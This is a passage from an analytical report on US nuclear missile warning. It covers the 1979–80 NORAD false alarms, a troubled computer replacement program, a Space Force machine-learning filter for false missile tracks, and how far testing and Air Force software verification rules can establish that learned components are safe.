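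Several investigations concluded that the chip was the cause. It does not fully explain the error, since a stray 2 can't turn zeros into 9,000 or 6. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. As with the 1979 alarm, the repairs had to work without a complete explanation, so checking every outgoing message is a better repair than replacing one chip.

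### A replacement that kept receding

NORAD still needed new computers. In 1981 the Air Force began five separate projects to replace the main parts of 427M, and it later combined them into the Cheyenne Mountain Upgrade. The completion date was repeatedly pushed back. The dates and costs below come from *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony by the head of GAO, Bowsher (1985), and from three GAO audits, all titled *Attack Warning* (1989, 1991 and 1992).

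| Date of estimate | Expected completion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1987 | $968 million |
| 1985 | 1992 at the earliest | Not stated |
| 1989 | About 1994 | At least $1.3 billion |
| 1991–92 | 1995, with some requirements left until later | More than $1.9 billion |

In 1989, after almost eight years of work, no phase of any of the five projects was operational. In 1990 the Air Force told Congress that the program would cost $1.58 billion, which was less than the auditors' figure. The Air Force had left out $182 million for testing, operating and maintaining the parts already delivered, and $124 million for known requirements, such as protecting the data links between Cheyenne Mountain and its backup sites against electromagnetic interference from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

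Some problems persisted for years after the false alarms. Bowsher testified that the Joint Chiefs had exempted NORAD from using the standard computers in August 1981, yet NORAD was still using them four years later. False events were also still occurring. NORAD's computers processed warning data differently from those at the three other main command centers, so the same sensor readings could produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained. GAO repeated the finding in 1986, according to a summary on The IT Law Wiki.

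The 1992 audit explained the problem most clearly. The Air Force had never drawn up an overall architecture, and each project worked to its own specification. GAO called the result an example of "how not to build a system." An architecture would have set out what each subsystem must do, what data the subsystems exchange and which standards they share.

The missing plan wasted money because nobody had calculated the total flow of messages, so teams bought computers that were too small. The Air Force spent $24 million on a larger machine for tracking objects in space. The contractor for another subsystem, which carried warnings from the sensors to the command centers, had to guess the workload and chose inadequate hardware that cost an estimated $28 million to upgrade. When the communications computers could not handle all the messages, engineers moved some of the work to the missile warning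 computers, which then also needed an upgrade.

Developers had also tuned their programs to particular machines. When the sensor communications project changed computer manufacturers, it could transfer only 155,000 of the 341,000 lines of code it needed. A second replacement was therefore recreating the problem it was supposed to solve, which was software tied to old hardware.

Recent audits of nuclear programs describe similar trouble. The best-documented case is Sentinel, which is mainly a replacement for the Minuteman III missile but also includes new launch centers and communications. Its costs rose enough to trigger a review required by law. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) records that the Pentagon then withdrew its approval for full development, along with the program's cost and schedule baselines. Defense Daily's *GAO*, a news report on the auditors' annual review of weapon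 programs, describes Sentinel as still restructuring in 2026, with significant design problems. This suggests that old and new equipment will overlap for longer than planned, as they did at NORAD, though it doesn't show that new warning software is in trouble.

The replacement of the Navy's E-6B aircraft more closely resembles what happened at Cheyenne Mountain, where the Air Force postponed requirements. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and serves as a backup airborne command post, a mission called Looking Glass, but its replacement will only relay orders. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 the military was still studying what to do about Looking Glass.

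The same primer records concern in Congress about whether the Pentagon can set priorities across NC3. In its defense legislation for 2014, Congress created a council to oversee the system. A council may help, but GAO criticized this kind of arrangement in 1991. Several Air Force commands were then running the upgrade by consensus, through boards and working groups, and no single manager had the authority to settle disputes.

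### Which failures could a machine learning component repeat?

Machine learning would probably increase the risk of test data reaching live displays. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers must train and test a warning model largely on simulated ones. They also need to test it again whenever they retrain it, so they would create convincing false attacks more often. A separate test center is still the right answer, but engineers will also want to try a new model on live sensor data before relying on it. They can do that safely if data flows only from the live system to the test system.

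The checks on outgoing messages compare what went into a message with what came out. They would detect corrupted messages as well with a learned model as with any other software, but they would miss the model's own errors. If a model wrongly counts 200 missiles and the system accurately transmits "200," the check passes.

Such an error would also be harder for people to spot. In June 1980 the false numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts. A mistaken model would be more likely to send the same plausible number to every post. The officers would then have only one of their 1980 clues left, that the sensors themselves had detected no missiles, and a display that merged data from several sources could hide that too.

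This complicates Bowsher's complaint that the command centers processed data differently. Two centers running different versions of a model could disagree about the same readings during an attack, with no time to find out why. But if all the centers run the same model, they will all make the same mistake. The arrangement Brown described in 1980 partly avoids both problems, because the officers' display boards showed the computer's output alongside direct indications from the sensors.

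The Pentagon could also impose a platform on warning centers again, for example by requiring them to use a general AI product bought for planning and office work. Computing power would be less of a problem than in 1970, but a product that suits most users could still be wrong for a task with strict time limits and almost no tolerance for error. More expertise would not necessarily prevent this, since NORAD's own experts identified the problem at the time and the Joint Chiefs overruled them.

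Having no one responsible for the whole system could do the most damage. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater found that the management of missile warning was divided among four major Air Force commands. Conventional software often stops or reports an error when it receives data in an unexpected form, but a learned model will usually accept slightly altered data and give a slightly worse answer with no error message. One organization could therefore weaken another's model by upgrading a radar's signal processing, and neither might notice. Someone would need the authority to make them test the upgraded radar and the model together.

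Other failures have little to do with machine learning. A worn chip can corrupt messages whatever software produced them, and the remedies are the same. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 that were serious enough to prompt threat assessment conferences. Real objects caused two of them. A radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to be heading for the United States. A better classifier might have helped with those. The other two came from the test data and the chip, and even a perfect classifier would not have prevented them.

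### Did the safeguards work?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that adding safeguards does not reliably help and can cause accidents, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and because people who trust a backup may take less care.

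The events of 1980 fit this argument well. The filler message that carried the false attack reports was a safeguard against broken lines. The higher conference on June 3 led to an aircraft being launched, although it was meant to calm everyone down. The June 6 alarm happened while NORAD was trying to find the cause of the previous one.

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Brown wrote that the right people had recognized the June errors within two or three minutes, and that starting bomber engines was a far smaller step than keeping armed bombers in the air, as the United States had done in the 1950s and 1960s. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked and that the country had been nowhere near nuclear war. Bowsher was more concerned and testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably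 close to premature reactions." These judgments are compatible, because bombers that took off by mistake could still have been many decisions away from an attack.

People caught all four errors, but four is a small sample. If officers misjudged one such alarm in five, they would still get four in a row right about 41 percent of the time. A larger sample is the 147 meetings that duty officers held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. None of those meetings ended in disaster, but most were probably easier cases.

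The conditions were also fairly favorable. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's argument, commanders might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been in crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, because the Soviet training launch that prompted a threat conference took place less than three months before the chip failed. The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American precautions. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a US defense official would not rule it out.

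Sagan is persuasive about safeguards that send messages or set forces in motion, which caused much of the trouble in 1980. The direct lines from the sensors to the command posts were a simpler safeguard, and they worked better. They triggered nothing on their own, and they let officers check the computer's picture against the sensors. That check exposed the error each time, and the human judgment that Brown praised depended on it.

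The later order to wait for direct sensor data made more use of those lines, but waiting could leave bombers less time to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater thought that Strategic Air Command had been right to send crews to their aircraft early, because bombers have only a few minutes to get away. Brown had a different concern, and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

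## Can machine learning cut false alarms without missing a real attack?

Brown's fear that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one is probably the best argument for using machine learning in missile warning. The Space Force has paid for software aimed at this problem, in a project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, and has published some results, which makes it the most useful public test case. The results suggest that the software can remove most false tracks, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep the track of every real missile.

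### A spam filter for missile tracks

The project won a 2022 contest for Space Systems Command staff that drew more than 80 entries. It was meant to solve a problem Kane describes in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*: Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The announcement compares the solution to a spam filter.

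False tracks are common because warning satellites detect heat from many sources besides missiles. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the sensors on the Defense Support Program satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The Space Force retired the last two of those satellites in September 2026. The filter is for their successors, the Space-Based Infrared System, which have more sensitive sensors. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company developing the filter, told the defense news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that false tracks increase as sensors become more sensitive.

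The existing software first turns sensor readings into tracks. The filter then uses dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false in real time. Its developers trained it on records of past tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the team planned to add the filter without disrupting the existing processing algorithms.

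Machine learning is fairly safe to use in a filter that only sorts finished tracks. Such a filter could hide a real missile but not create a false track, so its own mistakes would mostly be missed detections. It could still make a false alarm more convincing if operators gave extra weight to tracks that had passed it.

In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found it could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, promises a 70 percent cut from what is clearly the same project. The company doesn't explain the difference.

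### Did it enter service?

No public source confirms that the filter entered operational use. Sodders reported a total budget of $5.4 million and a plan for operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also said operational use would start in 2025. But the command's announcement of the contest's latest winners, *Space Systems Command Funds Five Fight Tonight Solutions to Pressing USSF Challenges* (Sodders, 2026), did not mention the filter. In November 2026 Agahi still described it as software that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful." The military doesn't announce every software update, so the filter could be in use without any public notice.

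A larger program may also have superseded the filter. Space Operations Command, part of the Space Force, says its operators accepted the FORGE processing software on September 23, 2025, and that the software also supports the Space-Based Infrared System. The filter's developers designed it for the older ground system, so the Space Force might have moved it into FORGE, dropped it or kept both.

The official announcements don't mention machine learning, but the supplier, SciTec (2025), said that the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack." This is much stronger evidence than the company's advertising for Golden Dome, because it describes software that operators accepted. Machine learning is therefore probably already in use in US missile warning, whatever happened to the filter. SciTec doesn't explain which tasks it performs or give any error rates.

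SciTec also said that the software was "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system," which lets crews detect more missiles, including fainter ones, sooner. If Stengel is right about sensitivity, FORGE should also produce more false tracks, unless its software removes them.

### What the filter would change for operators

The published figures imply about five real events a month (6,500 divided by 1,201 is 5.4), and the rest of the alarms are false. Removing 80 percent of the false alarms would leave about 240 for each real event. Removing 70 percent, Northrop's figure, would leave about 360.

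This would be a large improvement for a warning crew. A new track now appears about every seven minutes. With the filter, one would appear about every half hour, giving operators far more time to examine it. But more than 99 percent of the tracks that reached them would still be false. For even half of those tracks to be real, the filter would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks.

The difficulty is the low base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are the event sought. It is far lower for nuclear attacks than for missile launches. Suppose a model examined all 78,000 tracks in a year and wrongly labeled only one in a million as part of a nuclear attack. It would report about eight false attacks per century. If a real attack occurred once a century, eight of every nine attack reports would be false, even though the model mislabeled very few tracks. These numbers are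 invented, but they show why no warning model could be accurate enough to justify a launch by itself.

Operators dismiss nearly all of the 6,500 monthly events, and no President hears of them. The filter would therefore directly remove few alarms of the kind that frightened officials in Washington in 1979 and 1980. It could help nuclear safety indirectly, because a crew with fewer false tracks to dismiss may judge the difficult tracks better.

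The count of real events is also doubtful. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, around 2016, an Air Force officer said the infrared satellites tracked over 300 missile events and 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year. That is about 25 missile events a month, not five, and only about 33 other events for each missile event. Everstine, in *Spacecom*, reports that the US military had tracked more than 11,000 missile launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If the article dates from spring 2023, as it appears to, the rate was nearly 800 a month.

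These figures can't all use the same definition and cover the same period. The Space Force may count only some kinds of launch as a "real event" in the filter project, or its ratio may come from a quieter period before the war. The answer affects both the workload and how much the test proved, which depends on the number of real events in the test set.

### Would operators still see the doubtful tracks?

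The Space Force and its contractor describe the filter differently. The Space Force says the filter will reduce the "false events presented to operators," which suggests that operators will not see tracks judged false. Stengel described a system that flags an object as probably not a missile but still shows it to the operator, who makes the decision.

If the filter hides tracks and misjudges a real missile, that missile's track never reaches the screen, and the crew has no reason to look for it. Anita McCorvey, the Space Force official who proposed the project, said she wanted to leave operators only the final decision, but they cannot make that decision about a track they never see.

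If the filter only marks tracks as doubtful, a mistake is easier to correct. But the crew still has to deal with all 6,500 tracks, and the 80 percent reduction applies only to the number that get close attention. A crew that had found thousands of marked tracks to be false might also stop checking them. Even if someone did check, a real missile could stay on the doubtful list for a few minutes, a serious delay when the whole flight takes less than 30.

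Both descriptions could be accurate if the filter sorts tracks into three groups and hides only those it scores as almost certainly false. The most important number would then be the share of real missiles it hides, which neither organization has published for a system in use.

The Space Force could measure the miss rate with fairly little work. An 80 percent cut would hide about 5,200 tracks a month, or roughly 170 a day. Analysts could recheck all of them the next day against radar data, intelligence and public reports of launches. That would be too late to help in an attack, but it would reveal misses in peacetime and add real launches to the test record.

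### How much does a test with no misses prove?

A filter that discards no real events in a test may still discard some later. The more real events the test included, the lower the miss rate its result can support. The 100,000 total is misleading here because it includes false tracks, which can't show whether the filter misses missiles.

If a test includes *n* independent trials and no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If the filter misses a fraction *p* of real missiles, the chance that it catches all *n* in the test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

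The Space Force has not published how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, so any figure depends on an assumption about that number. The table shows results under three different assumptions.

| Assumed mix of the test set | Real events among 100,000 tracks | Highest miss rate the test does not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same as operations, 1 real per 1,200 false | About 83 | 3.6%, or 1 in 28 |
| Same as the count from around 2016 | About 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
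| Half real, half false | 50,000 | 0.006%, or 1 in about 17,000 |

The first assumption is plausible, since 100,000 tracks is about 15 months of operations at 6,500 a month, and the developers may have used all the records from such a period. But real launches are the most valuable training examples, and the developers also had years of older records, so they may well have added more launches from those. The third row is less likely, because collecting 50,000 real events at five a month would take centuries.

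The 3.6 percent figure is an upper limit, and the filter's true miss rate could be close to zero. But a test with 83 real events is too small to distinguish a nearly perfect filter from one that would miss about two real events a year. To exclude a miss rate above 1 in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 real events with no miss, which would take about 46 years to collect at the current rate.

Even these limits could be too optimistic. The rule assumes independent trials, but 20 launches of the same missile from the same test site are closer to one trial repeated than to 20 separate ones. The developers also chose the score below which the filter discards a track. If they picked a score that kept every real event in the test set, they guaranteed that the filter would miss none of them. Developers usually avoid this problem by choosing the score on one set of tracks and testing it on another,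 but the Space Force has not said whether this team did so.

The labels could also be wrong. The team used operational logs, which presumably record what operators concluded at the time. If operators once dismissed a real launch as false, they would have logged it as false, and a filter that discarded it would be scored as correct. "No real events discarded" may therefore mean that the filter discarded no events that people had already recognized as real.

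Each time developers retrain the filter, they create a new one with no track record. They can run it on past launches, but launches used in its training are not a fair test.

A crew with a filter that misses some launches could still detect more than a crew without one, because crews make mistakes too. Suppose an overloaded crew misses 2 percent of real launches. If a filter misses 1 percent but lightens the load enough that the crew misses only 0.5 percent of the rest, the total falls to about 1.5 percent. Nobody has published how often warning crews miss launches, so it isn't known whether the real rates are similar.

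### A mass attack is missing from the data

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every real event in the logs was something else, such as a test launch, a space launch or a strike in a conventional war. For nuclear attacks, the *n* in the rule of three is therefore zero, and the test sets no upper limit on the miss rate.

How serious this is depends on whether a mass attack would look like many ordinary launches at once or like something new. There is a good argument that it would look ordinary. A missile with a nuclear warhead has the same engines as one on a test flight, so it produces the same heat and climbs the same way. The features the Space Force lists describe single tracks, so the number of other tracks may not affect the filter. A large attack would also give the filter many chances to recognize a real missile. If it missed each missile 3.6 percent of the time,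 independently of the others, the chance of missing all of ten would be less than one in 100 trillion.

But the misses might not be independent. The filter depends on the tracking software that feeds it, and many missiles rising close together could produce merged or broken tracks unlike any in the logs. In its request for a threat-analysis engine, the Defense Innovation Unit said that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects," as Peck reported. If all the tracks in an attack were distorted in the same way, the filter might misjudge most of them. In an attack with only one or two missiles, the filter would have fewer chances to recover from an error.

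New weapons raise a similar problem. Stengel said that when countries develop or modify weapons, developers have to add them to the filter's training. They can do that after a new missile's first few tests, but not if its first observed flight is an attack. Satellites also change, and once the next generation replaces the Space-Based Infrared System, developers will have years of records from the old sensors but almost none from the new ones.

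Simulated attacks can fill some of these gaps, but they include only what their designers expected. Testing a filter on them is useful, but a filter that catches every simulated missile could still miss a real attack that differs from the simulations.

A simple rule to stop hiding tracks whenever the number of tracks jumps could limit the damage. Crews would then see everything when a miss would matter most. But the rule would also bring back many false tracks during a crisis, when the Space Force most wants them gone. McCorvey called removing them "essential during a conflict." Marking doubtful tracks but leaving them visible is probably the better compromise, because it keeps some of the benefit without anyone having to decide when a crisis has begun.

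### Would it have prevented the alarms on record?

Documented false alarms in missile warning fall into a few types, and a track filter would help with only some of them.

The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 began downstream of the sensors, so there were no tracks to filter. Agahi suggests a different use of AI that might help here, looking for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment or unreliable data. To catch these two alarms, the software would have needed to monitor the computers and message links as well as the sensors. NORAD's later check on outgoing messages does much of this with a few fixed rules.

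False alarms caused by natural or harmless signals are a better target for machine learning. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false warning, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* dates the Oregon radar's mistake over a falling rocket body to October 3, 1979. Sunlight set off the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983.

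A classifier with good examples of falling space debris might well have recognized the Oregon object. Moon echoes would have been harder to recognize. The Greenland radar was new in 1960, so its records would have contained few or no moon echoes, and a model's output for an unfamiliar signal is hard to predict. Machine learning works best on false signals that recur often, but experienced operators already dismiss those. The alarms that reached senior officers tended to be unusual ones, for which training data are scarce. A filter that removes 80 percent of all false tracks could therefore remove a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

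A filter would help least with real launches that crews misread. One example is the Soviet training launch near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on the evening of March 14, 1980. Launches there were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the President's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that both missiles would land on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom mentions two missiles, but Hart and Goldwater counted four in the exercise.

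Even a perfect filter would have passed these tracks, because the missiles were real. It was uncertain only where one of them would land, and that usually becomes clearer as sensors follow a missile for longer. Odom thought officers might have avoided the conference, but judged it prudent to have convened it.

A machine learning model trained on earlier launches from the same area, which had landed in Soviet territory, would have correctly predicted the same outcome in March 1980. But it would also have predicted a harmless landing in the first minutes of a real attack from that area, because every earlier launch in its data had been harmless. Software that estimates the landing area from the missile's own motion, and shows how uncertain the estimate is, would be safer than software that relies on where earlier missiles landed.

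The best-known case of this type occurred in Russia on January 25, 1995, after Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. It had become clear within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close the incident came to disaster, and some doubt that Russian leaders took the warning very seriously.

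A classifier trained on earlier Norwegian research rockets might not have recognized this one, which was bigger and flew higher. The launch notice would have been enough if someone had delivered it. A list of announced launches, linked to the warning display, would handle this kind of alarm more reliably than machine learning. A person would still need to check that the rocket on the screen was behaving like the one in the notice.

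### One model for both sensors

If a false track gets past the operators of one sensor, the two-sensor rule should catch it. Machine learning could strengthen that rule by making each sensor more accurate, or weaken it by giving both sensors the same faults.

Take again two independent sensors that each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and so are both wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that one learned model processes the data from both, and that 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault in the model that affects both at once. The chance of a double false alarm on any day is:

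- 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, from the shared fault;
- (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million, from coincidence.

The total is about 51 in a million, so a double false alarm becomes about fifty times more likely and would occur about once in 54 years. Almost all of the risk now comes from the small shared part. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones.

A shared model can make the system less safe even if it makes each sensor more accurate. Suppose it cuts each sensor's false alarms by 90 percent, to one day in 10,000. If 5 percent of the remaining false alarms still have a shared cause, double false alarms will occur on about five days in a million, five times as often as with the two less accurate but independent sensors. To break even, the model would have to cut each sensor's false alarms to one day in 50,000. Developers who reported only the accuracy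 of each sensor would show a clear improvement and miss the rise in double false alarms.

A model that fully merges the sensor data, like the one the Defense Innovation Unit wants, would leave no second report to check against. To protect as well as two independent sensors, it could raise a false alarm on no more than one day in a million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three million days (more than 8,000 years) of varied test data without a false alarm.

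Fusion can detect a missile that neither sensor would have reported alone, because a faint infrared signal and a weak radar return may each be unconvincing but are good evidence together. This helps most with missed detections, which the two-sensor rule makes somewhat more common. Crews could keep much of this benefit by using the fused result as an additional input while still requiring the satellite and the radar, each with its own software, to confirm an attack separately.

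But separate software would not guarantee independence. Two models can share a fault if the same company built both from the same code, or if both learned from the same simulated attacks. They can also share a fault through their training labels. If developers decided which radar tracks were real by checking what the satellites had reported, the radar model would learn to repeat the satellites' mistakes. It could then confirm a false alarm that an untrained radar operator would have rejected after seeing nothing on the radar.

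## Can old code and a learned component be verified together?

Test results on past tracks are only one kind of evidence that software is safe. For software that controls nuclear weapons, the Air Force also requires independent engineers to read the code, trace each safety requirement to the lines that implement it, and check again after a change. This process is part of verification, which means showing by analysis, test or proof that software does what its requirements say and nothing else that matters. The work is slow and expensive for old code, and part of it is impossible for a learned component because no programmer wrote the rules that the engineers would need to read. Old code and a learned component can still run side by side, but only if the parts that must never fail don't depend on the learned one.

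### Which software do the rules cover?

The main public rule is instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). Nuclear surety is the US program of rules and reviews meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. The instruction contains four standards, which require measures to prevent:

- a nuclear explosion from a weapon in an accident;
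- deliberate arming or launch without proper authority;
- inadvertent arming or launch;
- unauthorized access, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

The military services must certify software against these standards before using it in nuclear operations. But the instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the supporting equipment, facilities, procedures and people, without mentioning warning satellites or radars. For command and control, it refers to a separate, classified directive, so outsiders can't tell whether warning software has to pass similar checks. Like the always/never requirement, the four standards would not rule out a launch on false warning.

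The Department of the Air Force's manual 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), applies the standards to code. It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also covers some test equipment and any software that connects directly to these systems. Warning software isn't listed, and it probably doesn't count as directly connected, since people stand between a warning and a weapon. The old message system SACCS carries launch orders, but crews check each order before acting on it, and the public text doesn't make clear whether the manual covers such a system.

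The latest public edition of DAFMAN 91-119 includes changes from August 2022 and does not mention machine learning. More than 80 experts met to rewrite it, Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The meeting took place in June 2025, according to a photo caption by Catanach (2025), *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*. The Air Force expected to publish the new version that year, but it does not appear to be public. The current edition would probably still apply to a learned component inside a weapon. It counts "external parameters" and data files as software if they affect how the weapon operates, as the numbers inside a trained model would.

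Extending the manual to warning software would not be simple. Weapon software has a safe state, in which the weapon stays locked. The manual can therefore require software to return to that state after a serious fault, and it treats a failure to pass on a launch command as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. Warning software has no such state, because silence after a fault may hide an attack and a false alarm may help to start a war.

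### How do independent engineers check weapon software?

The manual organizes its checks around "critical signals," the commands that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Programs closer to such a signal undergo stricter checks.

| Check | Software it applies to | Who does it | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Programs that can start, change or validate a critical signal, or that share memory with one that can | A separate organization | Errors, unintended functions and sabotage |
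| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Programs that carry targeting data, pass signals along or test weapon parts | A separate organization | Failures to meet safety requirements |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Changed programs that only connect to the critical ones | Usually the developer | Side effects of the change |

The analysts must work for a different company from the developers, and the developers can't hire them onto the same program for at least three years. The analysts write their own tests and keep them secret, and even their error reports must not reveal which test found a fault. At the end, they should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the version the developers delivered.

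Independent checking takes a lot of money and time. Washington Technology's *Peraton awarded $360M ICBM software check contract* (2021) reports that the Air Force hired Peraton to do both kinds of independent check on its land-based missile software. The contract runs for 18 years and is worth $360.4 million, or about $20 million a year.

Much of verification is tracing requirements. Analysts derive detailed requirements from broad safety objectives, then derive tests from those requirements. They check the links in both directions to find objectives that have no requirement and requirements that serve no objective. Developers trace their own requirements down to the smallest unit of code, typically a single function.

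Analysts also read the source code. The Department of the Air Force manual requires all of it to be understandable and easy to audit, even code that another program generated. Analysts may use design documents and models, but cannot base their judgment on those alone.

The rules on test coverage start from a ban on unused code. The preferred way to find unused code is to run the tests and record which statements they execute. If no test executes a statement, either the program doesn't need it or the tests are incomplete.

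Under change control, the Air Force keeps a tamper-resistant record of each version and puts only certified versions into service. Developers must submit a complete release instead of sending critical software straight to operational units in frequent small updates, as commercial companies often do. When they change something, they use the traced links to decide how much to retest.

### Why is old code hard to verify?

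The manual makes some allowances for older software. If current standards aren't feasible, developers may modify a certified program under the standard its original developers used, such as one from 1988 or 1994. They must also keep the original programming language unless the safety office approves a change. For new software, the manual recommends only Ada, C and C++, and it requires special approval for assembly language, which SACCS's programmers used. Keeping an old language is often sensible, since a rewrite can introduce more faults than it removes, but it also leaves the Air Force dependent on a shrinking number of people who can read the code.

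Lost documentation is a particular problem for tracing. Suppose an engineer finds a line that discards every message longer than a certain length. It could be a mistake, a safety feature, or a workaround for a fault in a radar that the Air Force scrapped decades ago. The engineer can't determine from the code alone what its author intended the line to do.

Old programs may also depend on their hardware in ways that nobody wrote down. A programmer who needed to wait for a slow device might have had the computer count to 10,000, knowing how long that took on that machine. On a faster processor the count finishes too soon, and the program reads the device before it is ready, even though the instructions are all still correct. Because of this risk, the manual calls for a new independent check whenever a critical program is moved to a new processor or rebuilt with different tools.

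The same problem can arise when old code stays where it is but receives new kinds of data. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after liftoff because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. That software had worked well for years, and the routine that failed served no purpose after liftoff. A learned component could cause a similar failure in an old warning system. If a new classifier reported far more objects at once than the old one ever had, it might exceed a forgotten limit in a program that uses its output. Verifying each program separately would not reveal this.

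A long service record is good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, even the clean 40-year record reported for SACCS's IBM core rules out only failures more frequent than about once every 13 years. Engineers can also learn little from it about how the system would behave in conditions it has never met, such as a nuclear war. Large programs often contain faults that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

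### What happens to these checks when behavior comes from training data?

A learned component has two parts. One is an ordinary program that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. This program can be short, and analysts could check it much as they check other code. The other part is the set of numbers produced by training, which determine almost everything the component does.

Developers can't trace a requirement such as "report every submarine-launched missile" to any particular group of those numbers, because all of them contribute to each answer. They can instead trace it to the training data by listing which examples show submarine launches and under which conditions. This is worth doing because it exposes gaps in the data, but it only shows that developers considered a case, not that the model handles it correctly.

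Code review is the verification method that works least well on a learned component, because an analyst can print a model's million numbers but they are neither intelligible nor easy to audit. The search for sabotage is the part of review most affected. A hidden function in ordinary code has to exist as instructions, which a careful reader might find, whereas unwanted behavior in a model could be spread across the numbers and appear only for rare inputs. Analysts would also have to check where the training data came from and who labeled it, and the current manual doesn't describe how to do this.

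Statement coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because a simple network runs nearly the same statements for every input and one test could reach close to 100 percent. Researchers have proposed counting which of a network's internal units the tests activate, but a test set can activate every unit and still miss serious errors. It makes more sense to measure coverage of the conditions the system could face, such as missile types, weather and sensor faults, though this covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

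Change control still works fairly well with a learned component, since a model is a file that engineers can store, lock and compare. Rebuilding that file exactly is harder, because training the same model twice on the same data often gives slightly different numbers. Parallel processors may add values in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Developers can force a fixed order if they accept slower training, and the Air Force could require them to do so.

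But organizations may not want strict change control. For example, the Missile Defense Agency wants its staff to be able to reconfigure its radar classification database without the developer's review. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, a similar change to the data files of a critical weapon program would call for an independent check.

Adding a learned component makes retesting much more work. In ordinary code, engineers can trace a change to the functions it affects and retest only those. Retraining may alter every number in a model, so engineers cannot assume that any part is unaffected. A new version can also be more accurate overall but worse at recognizing one type of missile. The safe policy is to repeat every test after every retraining and to report results separately for each missile type.

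The manual's guidance on navigation suggests how it might apply to learned sensor fusion. A weapon may use two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. Neither source necessarily needs an independent evaluation, because each checks the other. But the program that merges them would most likely need a full cross-check analysis. By the same reasoning, a program that merges infrared and radar data for missile warning should get the strictest check available, but that check works least well on learned models.

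### Could more testing make up for it?

Engineers can test a model even if they can't read it, and cheap computing now lets them run many tests. But two papers from 1993 set out limits to what testing can establish.

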